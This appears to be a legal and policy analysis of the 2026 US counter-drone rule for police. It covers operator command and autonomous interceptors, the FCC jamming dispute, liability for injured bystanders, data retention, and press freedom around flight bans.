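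Under section 124.3(f), a superior of any rank may tell the operator to hold back or stop, but may not order an interception that the operator considers unjustified or disproportionate. The agency also may not punish an operator who refuses in good faith.

Either the police chief or the drone operator can prevent an interception, but only the operator can start one. Suppose the chief sees a drone racing towards the stands and tells the operator to bring it down. If the operator has a better camera picture and recognises a fire brigade drone, the operator may refuse, whatever the chief's rank. The chief can also forbid an interception that the operator wants, for example after hearing that a helicopter is approaching. This arrangement should reduce wrongful interceptions, but it lets an attacker through whenever either of them wrongly prevents one.

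The rule does not require the operator to wait for a superior's permission. But each agency must set out how the operator and the rest of the team communicate and agree, and a cautious agency could add a confirmation step. A five-second confirmation would use up half the time available in the earlier example of a fast drone detected at 2 km.

Legal independence also does little for an operator who has only a few seconds and a software label to go on.

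### An interceptor that homes in by itself

Suppose an officer sees a drone with an object hanging underneath fly towards a crowd, judges the drone a credible threat and launches an interceptor. The interceptor steers itself to the drone and fires a net when it gets close enough.

This probably complies with the rule, because the officer has chosen the target and ordered the attack, and software carries out that order. The operator must execute the command, but the rule doesn't require anyone to steer. Police use of interceptor drones is also consistent with the rule, which classes netting a drone in flight as mitigation and refers, in its section on testing, to drones that form part of a counter-drone system.

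In the earlier example, launching the interceptor before deciding whether to stop the drone gave the officer nearly 30 seconds to decide instead of 10. The rule allows the officer to use that extra time only if the interceptor waits near the target for approval, because the approval then counts as the command. If the interceptor attacks unless someone recalls it, the launch counts as the command, so the officer must judge the threat before launch and has only about 10 seconds.

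If the interceptor switches to a second drone on the way, the approval doesn't cover it, because the officer's judgement has to concern "the specific unmanned aircraft". The rule doesn't require the equipment to stop until an officer approves the new target, so a force that wants to stay within the law should buy an interceptor with this feature.

### A system set to fire automatically

Suppose a certified operator switches on a radio-takeover system before a match and sets it to land any unapproved drone that crosses a boundary. An hour later a drone crosses the boundary, and the software lands it within three seconds, before anyone has looked at it.

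A lawyer defending this arrangement would first cite section 124.3(e), which covers anyone who causes a system to affect a drone's flight, and argue that the certified operator did so by switching the system on. The lawyer could add that the rule lists entering restricted airspace as a sign of a credible threat, and that one strong sign can be enough.

The rest of the section makes this defence hard to accept. Officers must judge the threat in real time, before mitigation begins, from what they know about that aircraft, but the drone had not appeared when the operator switched the system on. The operator's independent judgement about whether to start an interception would also mean little if the software had already started it.

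Putting an officer on the loop, with a button to stop the system, only partly solves the problem. An attentive officer might see the drone, judge it a threat and deliberately let the system act, but would not have directly executed a command. The system would have done the same if the officer had been looking at another screen. The phrase "command or function" leaves a little room for argument, but it would be a stretch to say that an officer who does nothing has directly executed either one.

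The law may leave more to software once an officer has chosen the drone. If the officer approves a particular target, the software decides only when to fire the net. A single command against a group of drones might also be lawful, provided the officer had a present reason to regard each of them as a threat. The rule doesn't specify whether each drone requires its own command, which would matter a great deal in an attack by several drones.

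All of this is an interpretation of words written for people. The Department of Justice's text has 22 sections and does not mention autonomous interception or artificial intelligence. It uses "automated" and "automatically" only for clerical tasks: confirming that agencies have deleted data, issuing certificates and forwarding reports. It does explicitly state the ban on contractors and the limits on superiors.

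The equipment reviews might not close this gap. A radio-emitting product needs a new evaluation when its capabilities or functions change, so an update that let it choose targets would probably trigger one. But the rule describes that evaluation as a test for radio interference and effects on aviation safety systems, and doesn't require reviewers to measure how often the software would choose the wrong drone.

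Breaking the rule would not automatically make an interception a crime again. The Attorney General decides, with the Secretary of Homeland Security and other officials, whether an action fell outside the protection of the Act. A force that let software fire by itself could lose its accreditation without its officers facing charges for destroying an aircraft, but the officers could not count on that in advance. A sentence in the final rule stating whether software may start an interception would be more useful to police and manufacturers than these inferences.

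### Federal agencies and deputised officers

Federal agencies and local officers deputized on an FBI counter-drone task force follow separate federal policies instead of the rule. According to HSToday, the rule's definition of a credible threat is adapted from the standard federal teams have used since 2018, so the test for stopping a drone should be similar. The rule's requirements for a certified operator's personal command and its protection against a superior's order do not apply to these agencies and officers.

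A police officer could therefore work under two sets of rules. At a match where the officer serves as an FBI deputy, federal policy determines who gives the command. At a concert the following week, where the officer's own department runs the operation, section 124.3 applies. Federal policy might allow an autonomous system at the match that section 124.3 would forbid at the concert.

When federal and local teams protect the same event, the federal agency leads. It can assign equipment, radio frequencies and sections of airspace to the local team. But local officers who have not been federally deputised still act under their own authority, and a federal commander can't order them to stop a drone against their judgement.

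### Powers around military bases

Military powers come from another law, section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code. It lets the defence secretary authorise military and civilian staff to track, disrupt, seize or destroy drones that threaten certain facilities or assets, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Donohue notes that the energy secretary has similar powers at some nuclear sites.

On a military base, the commander decides whether to respond to a drone, whereas the police rule leaves that decision to the operator. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons governs how far the commander may let software choose targets.

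A commander's power to stop a drone is tied to the facility or asset and doesn't give general authority over the surrounding town. Soldiers who help at a public event need a separate legal basis, because the SAFER SKIES Act gives its new authority to police and prison agencies.

Banning drone flights is also different from authorising force against drones that break the ban. Zoldi's *Roving No‑Drone Zones or Rogue Authority?* criticises an FAA notice that created moving no-drone zones around certain government personnel and assets. Zoldi argues that Congress allowed a short list of departments to protect clearly defined places, but the notice appears to treat any drone inside a moving zone as a potential threat. A hobbyist who stayed in one place could end up inside a zone because a government convoy drove past. If being inside the zone were enough to justify stopping the drone, the FAA would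 in effect be extending a power that Congress had limited.

### Too few certified operators

The FBI set up its training centre after a presidential order of June 2025 and modelled it on its school for bomb technicians, according to the FBI's *Announcement of the NCUTC and Initial Training* (2025). *The Counter-UAS Certification Bottleneck* (Rohlfing, 2026) puts the number of police agencies and prisons in the United States at more than 18,500. By July 2026, the centre had 61 graduates from 46 agencies, or about one agency in 400.

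HSToday reports that the departments expect about 150 agencies to have certified operators within two years, and 1,500 to qualify for detection. The centre had been adding roughly six agencies a month since its first class graduated in November 2025. Adding another 150 over two years would require about the same pace, and reaching a total of 150 would require a slower one.

A prison that wanted a certified operator on duty day and night would need about five, if each worked 1,800 hours a year. The rule forbids an uncertified colleague from standing in, so an agency with only one certified operator can't lawfully use the equipment to stop a drone when that person is ill or asleep. This staffing problem could become a stronger practical reason for wanting automation than the seconds saved in an attack.

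Rohlfing, a US Navy officer writing in a personal capacity, proposes that states run the course with federally certified instructors. He acknowledges the risk that standards would diverge, but points out that states already teach a national emergency management system to a federal standard. The rule, which appeared a week after his article, lets other federal training providers teach the main course at additional sites if the Attorney General agrees, but it does not let states teach it.

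Agencies can also share operators. An accredited force may protect an event in a neighbouring town, under its own policy and with its own staff giving the commands. For a small town with one big festival a year, this makes far more sense than sending its only spare officer to train in Alabama. Sharing works less well for an unexpected drone, because the nearest certified operator may be an hour away.

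### Radio permission and changes to the rule

A trained officer with approved equipment may still lack permission to transmit. The SAFER SKIES Act sets aside the laws on aircraft, computers, satellites and wiretapping, but the rule's list of these laws does not include the Communications Act, which prohibits jamming. Under the rule, police must seek authorisation from the FCC.

The day after the rule came out, an order from the FCC (2026) gave police temporary permission to use radio-emitting systems on the list of approved products. The permission lasts 180 days, until late December 2026 if the period began when the order was released. It doesn't cover products not yet on that list, even where the police rule would otherwise let a trained crew use them.

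CTIA, the trade association for US mobile phone companies, has asked the FCC to reconsider. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), it argues that the FCC's staff departed from the commission's own interpretation of jamming and should reassess whether they had the authority to do so. CTIA's members have an interest in the outcome, since a jammer can cut off their customers, but the gap in the Act's list of laws gives the complaint some substance. If CTIA won, the decision would affect the jamming and perhaps the radio takeover that police prefer above crowds, but not nets or ramming interceptors.

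The interim rule may change too. The departments accepted comments until 4 September 2026 and asked specifically about sharing operators, penalties, privacy and whether certificates should expire, perhaps after three or four years. AAAE (2026), the association of US airport executives, was among those that commented. As of July, the defence bills for 2027 in Congress contained many other counter-drone provisions, according to *Drones and National Security* (Wakefield, Inman and colleagues, 2026).

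### Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union

In Germany, the police are mainly responsible for stopping drones over cities. The constitution allows soldiers to help in a natural disaster or an especially serious accident. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have sacrificed the passengers to save others. That objection does not apply to a drone with nobody on board.

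Another ruling, from 2013, is a bigger obstacle to a fast response. It requires the federal government to decide collectively, even in urgent cases, whether soldiers may respond to a disaster affecting more than one German state. The cabinet could not meet within 90 seconds, so in such a case it would have to give permission before the drone appeared. In November 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to simplify this decision and let soldiers use weapons against dangerous drones when the police need help.

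The Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 lets British police order a drone's pilot to land it. Senior officers can also authorise interference with a drone or its radio signals under the Police Act 1997. As in the American plan, someone of high rank approves the method beforehand. In October 2025 the defence secretary, John Healey, announced plans to give the armed forces a new power to shoot down unidentified drones over military bases.

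The British Act of 2021 gives its powers to people but, unlike American law, does not require a certified operator to give each command personally. The German constitutional rules govern who may send soldiers but do not specify who or what selects the drone to be stopped.

The European Union's plans deal more with equipment and coordination than with legal powers. In October 2025 the European Commission proposed a drone defence initiative that was to be partly working by the end of 2026 and complete by the end of 2027. National law would still determine who could stop a drone over a European city. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and its list of high-risk police uses does not mention counter-drone systems.

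## Harm to bystanders and who answers for it

Every way of stopping a drone over people can hurt someone, even when it works. The 2026 police rule requires officers to weigh that danger before they act, but an injured bystander must seek compensation under other laws.

### What can go wrong over a crowd

| Method | If it works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Radio takeover | The drone lands where the operator sends it, which has to be clear of people | The drone may fly on, hover or crash |
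| Jamming | The drone may land, fly home or crash, and other radio users may lose their signal | The drone flies on, and other users may still lose their signal |
| Net on a tether | The interceptor tows the drone away | The net misses, or the drone breaks loose and falls |
| Net without a tether | The drone and net fall together | The net falls alone |
| Ramming | Parts of two aircraft fall | The interceptor flies past at speed, perhaps towards people |
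| Laser | A damaged drone falls, possibly on fire | The beam continues past the target |

A moving drone that is disabled in the air keeps travelling forward as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power 60 metres up takes about 3.5 seconds to reach the ground, by which time it is falling at 34 m/s (77 mph). It lands about 52 metres further on if it was flying at 15 m/s, and about 140 metres further on if it was flying at 40 m/s. Air resistance shortens these distances, but an officer who waits to disable a fast drone until it is over the last row of parked cars may drop it on the people beyond them.

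Falling drones have injured people even when nobody had intercepted them. In 2015 a drone weighing about a kilogram hit a building and fell on a woman at Seattle's Pride parade, knocking her unconscious. At a light show in Orlando in December 2024, a drone struck a seven-year-old boy, who needed heart surgery. These accidents show how serious the injuries can be, but agencies have published very little about how often interceptions would cause them.

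The drone's cargo may be more dangerous than the drone, since explosives can go off on landing and a parcel can come loose in the air. Under the rule, an accredited bomb squad must deal with any suspected explosive device, so a good landing area needs clear ground and enough space around it to keep people away.

Jamming can harm people who are far from the drone. A spectator with chest pain may be unable to call an ambulance, or paramedics may lose contact with their control room. To let police use approved equipment, the FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026) waived 18 parts of the agency's rules "to the extent necessary", including those that govern mobile phones, police and fire radio, aviation radio and the wireless monitors that hospitals attach to patients. The waiver is not evidence that police have disrupted any of these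 services.

Counter-drone systems can jam a crewed aircraft's navigation signals, hit it with a stray laser beam, or send an interceptor into it. Precautions can also cause harm, as when the sudden closure of El Paso's airspace diverted medical flights.

### The proportionality test

Section 124.3(c) of the rule, in the Department of Justice's text, sets four requirements:

1. Officers should warn the pilot first, if they have the equipment and the time.
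2. They must use the least disruptive effective means available.
3. Before disabling, damaging or destroying a drone, they must consider whether the threat outweighs the risk to public safety.
4. They must not act if the interception would be more dangerous than the drone.

The risks to be weighed include falling debris, damage to people or property on the ground, disrupted communications and danger to aircraft.

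The rule doesn't define "least disruptive". A tethered net might drop a drone on someone, while a jammer launches nothing into the air but might cut off thousands of calls. A force has to decide how to compare these harms, preferably before an event. The rule also limits the choice to "available" equipment, so a force that bought only a jammer years earlier has no gentler option.

The fourth requirement depends heavily on where the drone would land. Suppose a falling drone hits everyone within one square metre. In a packed standing section with two people per square metre, it would hit about two people. In a car park with one person per 200 square metres, it would hit someone about once in 200 falls. If a quarter of those hit were seriously injured, the average would be 0.5 serious injuries per fall in the standing section and about 0.001 in the car park.

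Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the drone is being used for an attack that would seriously injure 20 people. Leaving it alone would cause 0.2 serious injuries on average. Bringing it down would be justified over the car park but not over the standing section. If the chance of an attack rose to 10 per cent, the expected harm would be two serious injuries, and bringing it down over the crowd could also be justified.

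That last result assumes that the interception prevents the attack. If the drone carries a bomb that explodes on impact, bringing it down over the crowd may cause the harm the attacker intended. Officers therefore need to compare what would happen with and without the interception, not just judge how dangerous the drone is.

### Applying the test in seconds

Software could do part of this comparison almost instantly. It could use the drone's height, speed and direction to estimate where the wreckage would land, and check that spot against a map of the crowd. It could then remove unsuitable methods from the operator's screen and show how long the drone would remain over a safe area. A drone flying at 40 m/s crosses a 100-metre car park in 2.5 seconds, so an operator could hardly work this out unaided.

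The other half of the comparison is harder to automate, because software can estimate the number of people below a drone more reliably than the chance that its pilot wants to kill them. The rule also requires "personnel" to weigh the risks, and a certified operator has to give the command. A program that estimates how many people are below the drone and leaves the judgement to the operator fits these requirements well.

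A safety lock that blocks interceptions over dense crowds would also fit, since it would never start an interception. But it could block the only chance to stop a real attack, or rely on a map that was an hour out of date. An operator should be able to override the lock, and the system should record the override.

Police can decide much of this before the event. The operations plan has to assess the site and the possible consequences for public safety, and it can include maps and diagrams. Planners could mark safe landing areas, hospitals, helicopter routes and places where only radio takeover is acceptable. The map has to change with the time of day, because a car park that is almost empty during a match may be crowded ten minutes after it ends.

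The rule requires less written analysis for major events. If an event has a federal security rating, its plan can satisfy the risk assessment by listing the equipment, airspace and coordination arrangements "from which the assessment can be derived". This saves work when federal agencies have already studied the site, but it also means that a large stadium's plan may not specify where a drone can safely come down, which is the most useful thing for an operator with ten seconds left to know.

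### The dispute over jamming

The SAFER SKIES Act doesn't expressly exempt police from section 333 of the Communications Act, which bans deliberate interference with authorised radio communications. But on 2 July 2026, FCC staff concluded that police who comply with the SAFER SKIES Act are immune.

The FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act* (2026) interprets the section's ban on interfering with radio communications, which applies to any "person", as excluding the federal government. The Supreme Court has held that someone acting as the government's agent shares its protection, unless they exceed their authority or the government had no power to give it. FCC staff concluded that local police are closely enough tied to the federal government to share its immunity, because they receive federal training, use federally approved equipment and are subject to federal oversight.

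CTIA, the mobile phone companies' trade association, disputes that conclusion. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, CTIA argues that the immunity covers only agents of the federal government and that local police act independently. The 2026 police rule gives this argument some support, since it describes a local force working alongside federal teams as acting "under its own certified authority".

The regulator's staff mentioned a second argument but did not decide it. The SAFER SKIES Act expressly lets police interfere with the radio communications used to control a drone, and Congress would hardly have granted that power while intending section 333 to forbid its use. This is probably the better argument for jamming a drone's control link, but it gives much less support if the jammer also cuts off a spectator's phone call.

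CTIA has practical demands as well. It wants the FCC to:

- begin with a closely monitored pilot programme;
- make police jamming secondary to other radio use, so that it may not cause harmful interference;
- apply the "stop buzzer" rules, under which other users can contact someone able to shut the transmitter down;
- require police to notify affected licence holders, coordinate with them or get their approval before deploying a jammer;
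- replace the waiver of 18 rule parts with narrower ones.

A stop buzzer would be too slow for a jammer that runs for 20 seconds, but it would help if a crew left the jammer on by mistake. Advance notice would be more useful, because a phone company could tell police which frequencies carry emergency calls near the stadium. The prior approval that CTIA demands could let a company delay protection for an event. Notice and coordination would avoid that delay.

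The FCC does not appear to have ruled on CTIA's petitions, on which replies were due on 29 September. Meanwhile, the full commission voted unanimously on 19 November to let state prisons jam mobile phones (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Unanimously Approves Prison Jamming Order*). The order treats contraband phones as a new category of unauthorised signal.

Opponents of the prison plan raised similar concerns. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, called the plan unlawful and unnecessary in its *Letter to FCC Regarding Combating Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* (2026). In February, according to Broadband Breakfast, CTIA complained that nobody had explained how jamming could work "without blocking legitimate communications". Days before the vote, CTIA was still seeking stronger protection for emergency communications, according to Keith's *Wireless Industry Seeks Changes to FCC’s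 Proposed Prison Phone Jamming Rules* (2026).

The prison vote suggests that the commissioners are willing to permit jamming, but it doesn't settle the dispute over drones. Its legal reasoning depends on the phones being contraband, whereas most phones in a stadium are legal.

### An interceptor nets a delivery drone

Suppose a drone with an object hanging underneath flies towards a football stadium. A certified operator reasonably judges it a credible threat and orders an interceptor drone to net it. On the way, the interceptor's software switches its target to a delivery drone on an approved route nearby. The interceptor nets the delivery drone, but the tether snaps and the delivery drone falls, breaking a spectator's collarbone. The first drone turns out to belong to a hobbyist.

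If nets are not on the federal list of authorised technologies, the force exceeded its authority under the Act and is in a much weaker position. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026), a legal summary from an association of security professionals, mentions only radio methods when describing the list, but we assume here that nets are on it.

The operator may have followed the rule by checking that the intruder was not on an approved flight, but nobody checked the delivery drone because nobody had selected it as a target.

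| Who | Possible fault | Main obstacle to a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Did not notice the switch, or noticed too late to recall the interceptor | Legal immunity for individual officers |
| Approving official | Signed a plan that omitted the delivery route or allowed nets too near the crowd | Not automatically liable for a subordinate's mistake |
| Police agency | Trained the crew badly or chose unsuitable equipment | State limits on suing public bodies |
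| Interceptor's maker | Let the interceptor change targets without new approval, or fitted a weak tether | The spectator must prove a defect |
| Software supplier | Wrote a tracking program that confused two nearby drones | Courts disagree on whether software alone is a "product" |

The spectator can't sue anyone simply for breaking the rule, because section 124.20 creates no private right to enforce it. A federal civil rights claim would probably also fail. In *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official's carelessness does not by itself violate the constitutional right to due process. Qualified immunity also protects individual officers unless they violated a clearly established right, and little case law on counter-drone operations exists to establish one. A city is liable under the same civil rights law only if its own policy or custom caused the violation.

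An ordinary negligence claim under state law is more promising. Many states allow such claims against public bodies, but they often cap the damages, set short deadlines or exempt policy decisions. The agency might argue that the SAFER SKIES Act, which overrides state bans on interception, also blocks a claim for medical costs. Whether it does is less clear, because permission to do something doesn't usually settle who pays when it goes wrong. The immunity the FCC recognised wouldn't help the agency, since it concerns radio interference, not physical injury.

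The maker may be the easiest party to hold responsible. The spectator could argue that a safer design was available, in which the interceptor turned away until an officer approved the new target. The maker might reply that the operator should have recalled the interceptor. That reply would be weak if the screen still showed the interceptor following the intruder, because research on automation bias gives makers good reason to expect hurried operators to trust a display.

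Two federal protections for manufacturers probably wouldn't apply. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected contractors that build military equipment to detailed specifications approved by the federal government, so that protection is unlikely to cover an interceptor that a city buys ready-made. The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits claims against sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology, but only when the claims arise from an act of terrorism, which would not include a hobbyist's drone flight.

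If a different company supplied the tracking software, the maker could try to recover its losses under their contract. The spectator might also sue the supplier directly, but would need access to the system's records to prove which part failed.

The outcome would be different if the operator had been working as an FBI deputy. Courts have generally treated local officers on federal task forces as federal agents, so the spectator would probably have to sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act. That law allows negligence claims but not claims based on discretionary policy judgements, and the government would no doubt argue that the decision to stop the drone was such a judgement.

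The spectator may well receive nothing, because the operator acted reasonably, the agency was immune and the evidence of a defect was inconclusive. A city could prevent this by promising to compensate injured bystanders regardless of fault. This would cost little if interceptions are rare, and the public that the system protects would pay instead of the injured spectator.

### Reports, audits and fines

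An agency must notify the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security immediately whenever its counter-drone action causes an injury, damages property or interferes with a lawful drone.

A written report must follow within 48 hours and describe the threat, the equipment, any harm to people or property, and anything that went wrong. Each agency also submits a summary every six months, including the number of interceptions, compliance problems and lessons learned. The FBI compiles this information and a list of aviation safety incidents for reports and briefings to Congress.

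The Attorney General's office, with the Department of Homeland Security and the FAA, audits agencies "periodically". The FBI can suspend an operator's certificate or an agency's accreditation for breaking the rule. It must normally give its reasons in writing, and the operator or agency then has 30 days to request a review by a Justice Department official who had no part in the decision. If the public is in danger, the FBI can suspend first and explain within three days.

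Fines can reach $100,000 per violation, but they apply only to stopping drones while knowingly neglecting the required federal coordination, such as advance notice or the 48-hour report. They don't penalize hurting someone, so a force that carelessly netted the wrong drone but filed every notice on time would face no fine under this provision. The rule does allow suspension for a disproportionate interception, which may worry a police force more than a fine.

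### What an investigator would need

To work out who was responsible for the spectator's injury, an investigator would need to reconstruct a few seconds in detail. The rule requires only some of the necessary records:

| Record | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Hardware, firmware and software versions | In the operations plan and the 48-hour report |
| Time and place of the interception | In the 48-hour report |
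| Reason for treating the drone as a threat | In the 48-hour report and in an audit trail kept for at least six years |
| Signals between the drone and its pilot | Deletion within 180 days, with exceptions for investigations and lawsuits |
| Radar tracks and camera pictures | No general duty to keep them |
| What the software recommended and displayed | Not mentioned |
| When the operator approved the target, and when the software changed it | Not mentioned |

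The outcome of the case could depend on the last two records. If the screen warned of the switch 0.7 seconds before the net fired, the operator had no realistic chance to react, so attention would turn to the maker. If the warning appeared ten seconds before, the operator would have more to explain. A report that gives only the time of the interception can't show which of these happened. The system would need to record the time of each recommendation, approval and change of target to a fraction of a second.

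The version number is useful only if someone keeps a working copy of that version. Minor updates don't require a new federal evaluation, so the interceptor could be running different software by the time an investigator examines it. The rule requires the agency to record the number but does not require the maker to preserve the program. A force could add that requirement to its purchase contract.

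Deletion deadlines are meant to protect privacy, but they can also destroy evidence. California, for example, gives people six months to file an injury claim against a public body, slightly longer than the 180 days the rule allows for keeping signals. An agency can keep the signals longer if it expects a lawsuit, but it should decide to do so on the day of the accident rather than wait for a claim.

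People outside the agencies may have trouble getting details of counter-drone operations, because police must mark their plans and reports as sensitive and use available legal means to keep operational details out of public records requests and civil lawsuits. State records laws still apply, and a court can order disclosure. The National Transportation Safety Board, the independent federal agency that investigates air accidents, could also examine a drone crash that seriously injures someone, because its rules generally count such a crash as an accident.

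Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full report might reveal gaps in a stadium's defences. But an attacker would learn very little from the time an officer approved a target or the moment software switched to another. Police could release those details to the injured spectator without describing the rest of the system.

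## Privacy, protest and the press

A counter-drone system gathers information about people even if it never stops a drone. At a protest, the equipment that protects the crowd can also show police who is filming with a drone and where they are standing.

### What a system can learn about a pilot

A drone and its controller constantly exchange radio signals, which carry the pilot's commands, the drone's position and speed, and usually live video. A system that reads these signals may also get the drone's serial number and the location of the pilot or the take-off point.

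Some of this information is already public. A drone's Remote ID broadcast gives its serial number, position and speed, and the location of its controller or take-off point. Anyone nearby can receive it with a phone app. The broadcast doesn't include the pilot's name, but police can ask the FAA who registered the drone.

A federal appeals court upheld the Remote ID rules against a drone owner's challenge in *Brennan v. Dickson*, according to *Wiley Represents AUVSI in Amicus Brief Used by DC Circuit* (2022), a press release from a law firm that supported the rules. The court held that pilots generally can't expect the location of a drone in flight to stay private. It considered the rules as a whole, so a pilot could still object to a particular use of the data.

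Police can get the rest only by intercepting the link between the drone and its controller:

| Information | Without interception | By interception |
|---|---|---|
| Drone's position and speed | Radar, cameras or Remote ID | Yes |
| Serial number | Remote ID | Yes |
| Pilot's position | Remote ID, or officers who see the pilot | Yes |
| Pilot's commands | No | Yes |
| Live video | No | Yes, if the system can decode it |

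In the Department of Justice's text of the 2026 police rule, the legal protection for a drone's serial number depends on how police obtain it. A number taken from the private link is a "control communication", with limits on its use, but the same number picked up from the public broadcast has no such protection. A journalist who obeys the Remote ID rules therefore has less privacy under the police rule than one whose drone broadcasts nothing.

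Video can reveal the most, since it might show a back garden or a reporter meeting a source. It counts as a control communication only if the pilot is navigating by it because other data are missing or inadequate. Operators don't have to decide immediately whether it qualifies, but they must stop intercepting a video stream once it is clear that the pilot isn't using it for control.

The 2026 rule gives only police and prison staff the power to intercept control signals. *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems National Action Plan Legislative Proposal*, a federal draft bill from 2022, would also have given this power to the owners of airports and critical infrastructure.

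### Keeping, sharing and deleting the data

Section 124.14 of the rule sets different limits for different data:

| Data | How long police may keep them |
|---|---|
| Control signals of a drone that poses no threat | Until they have judged the threat, then delete as soon as practicable |
| Other control signals | As long as necessary, up to 180 days |
| Signals needed for an investigation, a prosecution or a lawsuit, or under a specific law | Longer than 180 days, if they notify the FBI |
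| Signals that support an ongoing security operation | Until the operation ends, with a review every 90 days |
| Anonymous statistics about drone flights | No limit |
| Radar, camera and microphone recordings | No limit in this rule |

The exception for investigations is easy to use. An open case file that lists the signals as evidence is enough, even if the case concerns a minor flight violation. The security exception is narrower. It requires a specific threat, so a standing plan to protect a stadium doesn't qualify.

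The rule is less clear about state public-records laws. One paragraph doesn't let police keep signals merely because a general records schedule covers them. Another requires police to keep them if they can't comply with both the state law and the 180-day limit. An agency's lawyer could reasonably read these provisions either way.

Police may share control signals only for enforcement related to the drone flight that prompted the operation, or for aviation safety. If the signals reveal that someone was at a protest, officers can't pass them to a detective working on an unrelated burglary, unless the detective could lawfully get the same information another way. Police also may not buy intercepted signals from a company that had no authority to intercept them.

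Systems may pick up other signals by accident, such as someone's phone call. Police must delete these as soon as practicable unless they are relevant to counter-drone work, law enforcement or national security. The "law enforcement" exception is broad and hard to reconcile with the limits on sharing control signals. Operators must also use the narrowest settings that still work, which protects privacy more than the deletion rule does because the system collects less in the first place.

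### Searches, seizures and evidence

The SAFER SKIES Act exempts police who follow the rule from the wiretapping laws, but Congress can't override the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The rule also requires police to comply with the amendment.

Receiving a Remote ID broadcast is almost certainly not a search, because the broadcast is meant for anyone nearby. Decoding a private video link is much more likely to be one. Intercepting the pilot's commands is harder to classify, since they reveal little except how the drone is flying. Even if interception is a search, a court might accept it without a warrant when a drone seems about to hurt someone. That argument is weaker when a receiver runs all day without a particular threat.

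Taking over a drone by radio or catching it in a net is a seizure because it deprives the owner of the drone, even if the owner gets it back an hour later. The seizure's lawfulness depends largely on whether officers had good reason to think the drone was dangerous. Police may also confiscate a drone on the ground if it posed a credible threat, or under their ordinary powers, for example as evidence of a crime.

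Seizing a drone doesn't give police the right to search its memory card. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The same reasoning fits a memory card that holds a reporter's footage. The Privacy Protection Act of 1980 also restricts searches for journalists' unpublished material, with exceptions when the journalist is a suspect.

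Section 124.3(d) forbids police to use the counter-drone power for the "sole purpose" of collecting evidence, or as a substitute for a wiretap order. Officers who suspect that a burglar is using a drone to inspect houses can't intercept its signals just to build a case. But officers protecting a prison from smugglers' drones may use the evidence they find while doing so.

The word "sole" leaves a gap, because police can often cite a protective purpose too. The Supreme Court applied a stricter test to roadblocks in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000). It struck them down because their primary purpose was to find drugs, although the city said they also served road safety. A defendant could argue that courts should apply the same primary-purpose test to a drone receiver.

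### A journalist above a protest

Under the rule, police may not use the power "solely" to monitor, deter or disrupt people exercising First Amendment rights. They also may not consider protected activity when deciding whether a drone is a credible threat.

Suppose a journalist is flying a small drone beside a protest march, about 60 metres up and clear of the crowd. The journalist doesn't know that the FAA closed the airspace ten minutes ago at the request of the police.

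Under the threat definition, officers must ignore the filming, but they may consider that the drone is in closed airspace. They could check their reasoning by imagining the drone on the same path with its camera off. If they can't explain what danger it would pose, they have no credible threat and should look for the pilot instead. If a police helicopter were approaching at the same height, they might have good reason to stop the drone whatever it was filming.

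The "solely" clause gives the journalist less protection than the threat definition does. If a commander wants both to stop the filming and to enforce the flight ban, the clause doesn't forbid disrupting the journalist, because that is not the only purpose. The threat definition still excludes the filming from the decision, whatever other reasons the commander has.

Section 124.14 adds duties that don't depend on the word "solely". At a protest, police must take steps to collect and keep as little information as possible about the people taking part. Police also may not use counter-drone data to track people or build records on them for exercising their rights.

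The flight ban weakens this protection too. Before the airspace closed, police would have had to delete the drone's signals once they decided it was harmless. Now they can open a case about the flight violation and keep the signals, including the journalist's position, for as long as the case requires. The case file would contain much of the same information as a record of the journalist's reporting.

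Some things people do at protests are not protected. *Preparing for Hostile Drones in Urban Environments* (Townsend-Drake, 2024), a report to which British police contributed, lists protest among the worrying uses of drones and describes how Greenpeace dropped a smoke bomb from a drone onto a store of nuclear material. Officers could certainly count such an act towards a threat, but the same reasoning does not apply to a drone that only films.

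Both clauses bind state and local police, but not federal immigration agents or the FAA, which decides where to ban flights. The most serious recent disputes about drones and the press have involved the FAA and immigration agents.

### Flight bans during immigration operations

In October 2025, during a large immigration operation, the FAA banned drones within 15 nautical miles of downtown Chicago at the request of the Department of Homeland Security. The ban covered about 940 square miles, including part of Lake Michigan.

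On 16 January 2026 the FAA went further and banned drones nationwide within 3,000 feet of the department's buildings and vehicles, up to 1,000 feet above them. Zoldi had criticised these moving zones as an extension of the government's powers. Gambhir (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported that the ban was to last 21 months and that immigration agents often used unmarked rental cars. Pilots who came too close risked prosecution and the loss of their drones.

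Each vehicle closed about one square mile of airspace. Minneapolis covers about 58 square miles, so roughly 70 well-spaced vehicles could have closed the airspace over the whole city. The government had sent more than 3,000 agents there. A car at 30 mph would move its zone 3,000 feet in 68 seconds, so a flight that was legal at take-off could break the ban about a minute later.

Robert Levine, a photojournalist in Minneapolis, challenged the ban in March. *Levine v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2026), a case summary by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which represents him, describes his claims that the ban was too vague, discouraged newsgathering and broke the law on how agencies make rules. Gambhir added that the FAA had ignored its own regulations, which require it to state the hazard and give accredited reporters someone to ask for permission.

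On 15 April, five days after Levine asked the court for temporary relief, the FAA replaced the ban with an advisory that carries no penalties. The advisory still warns that agencies may destroy drones they consider a credible threat. The National Press Photographers Association cautioned that flying near the department's operations "still carries some risk", according to The Dissenter's *FAA Will No Longer Pursue Charges For Journalists Who Fly Drones*.

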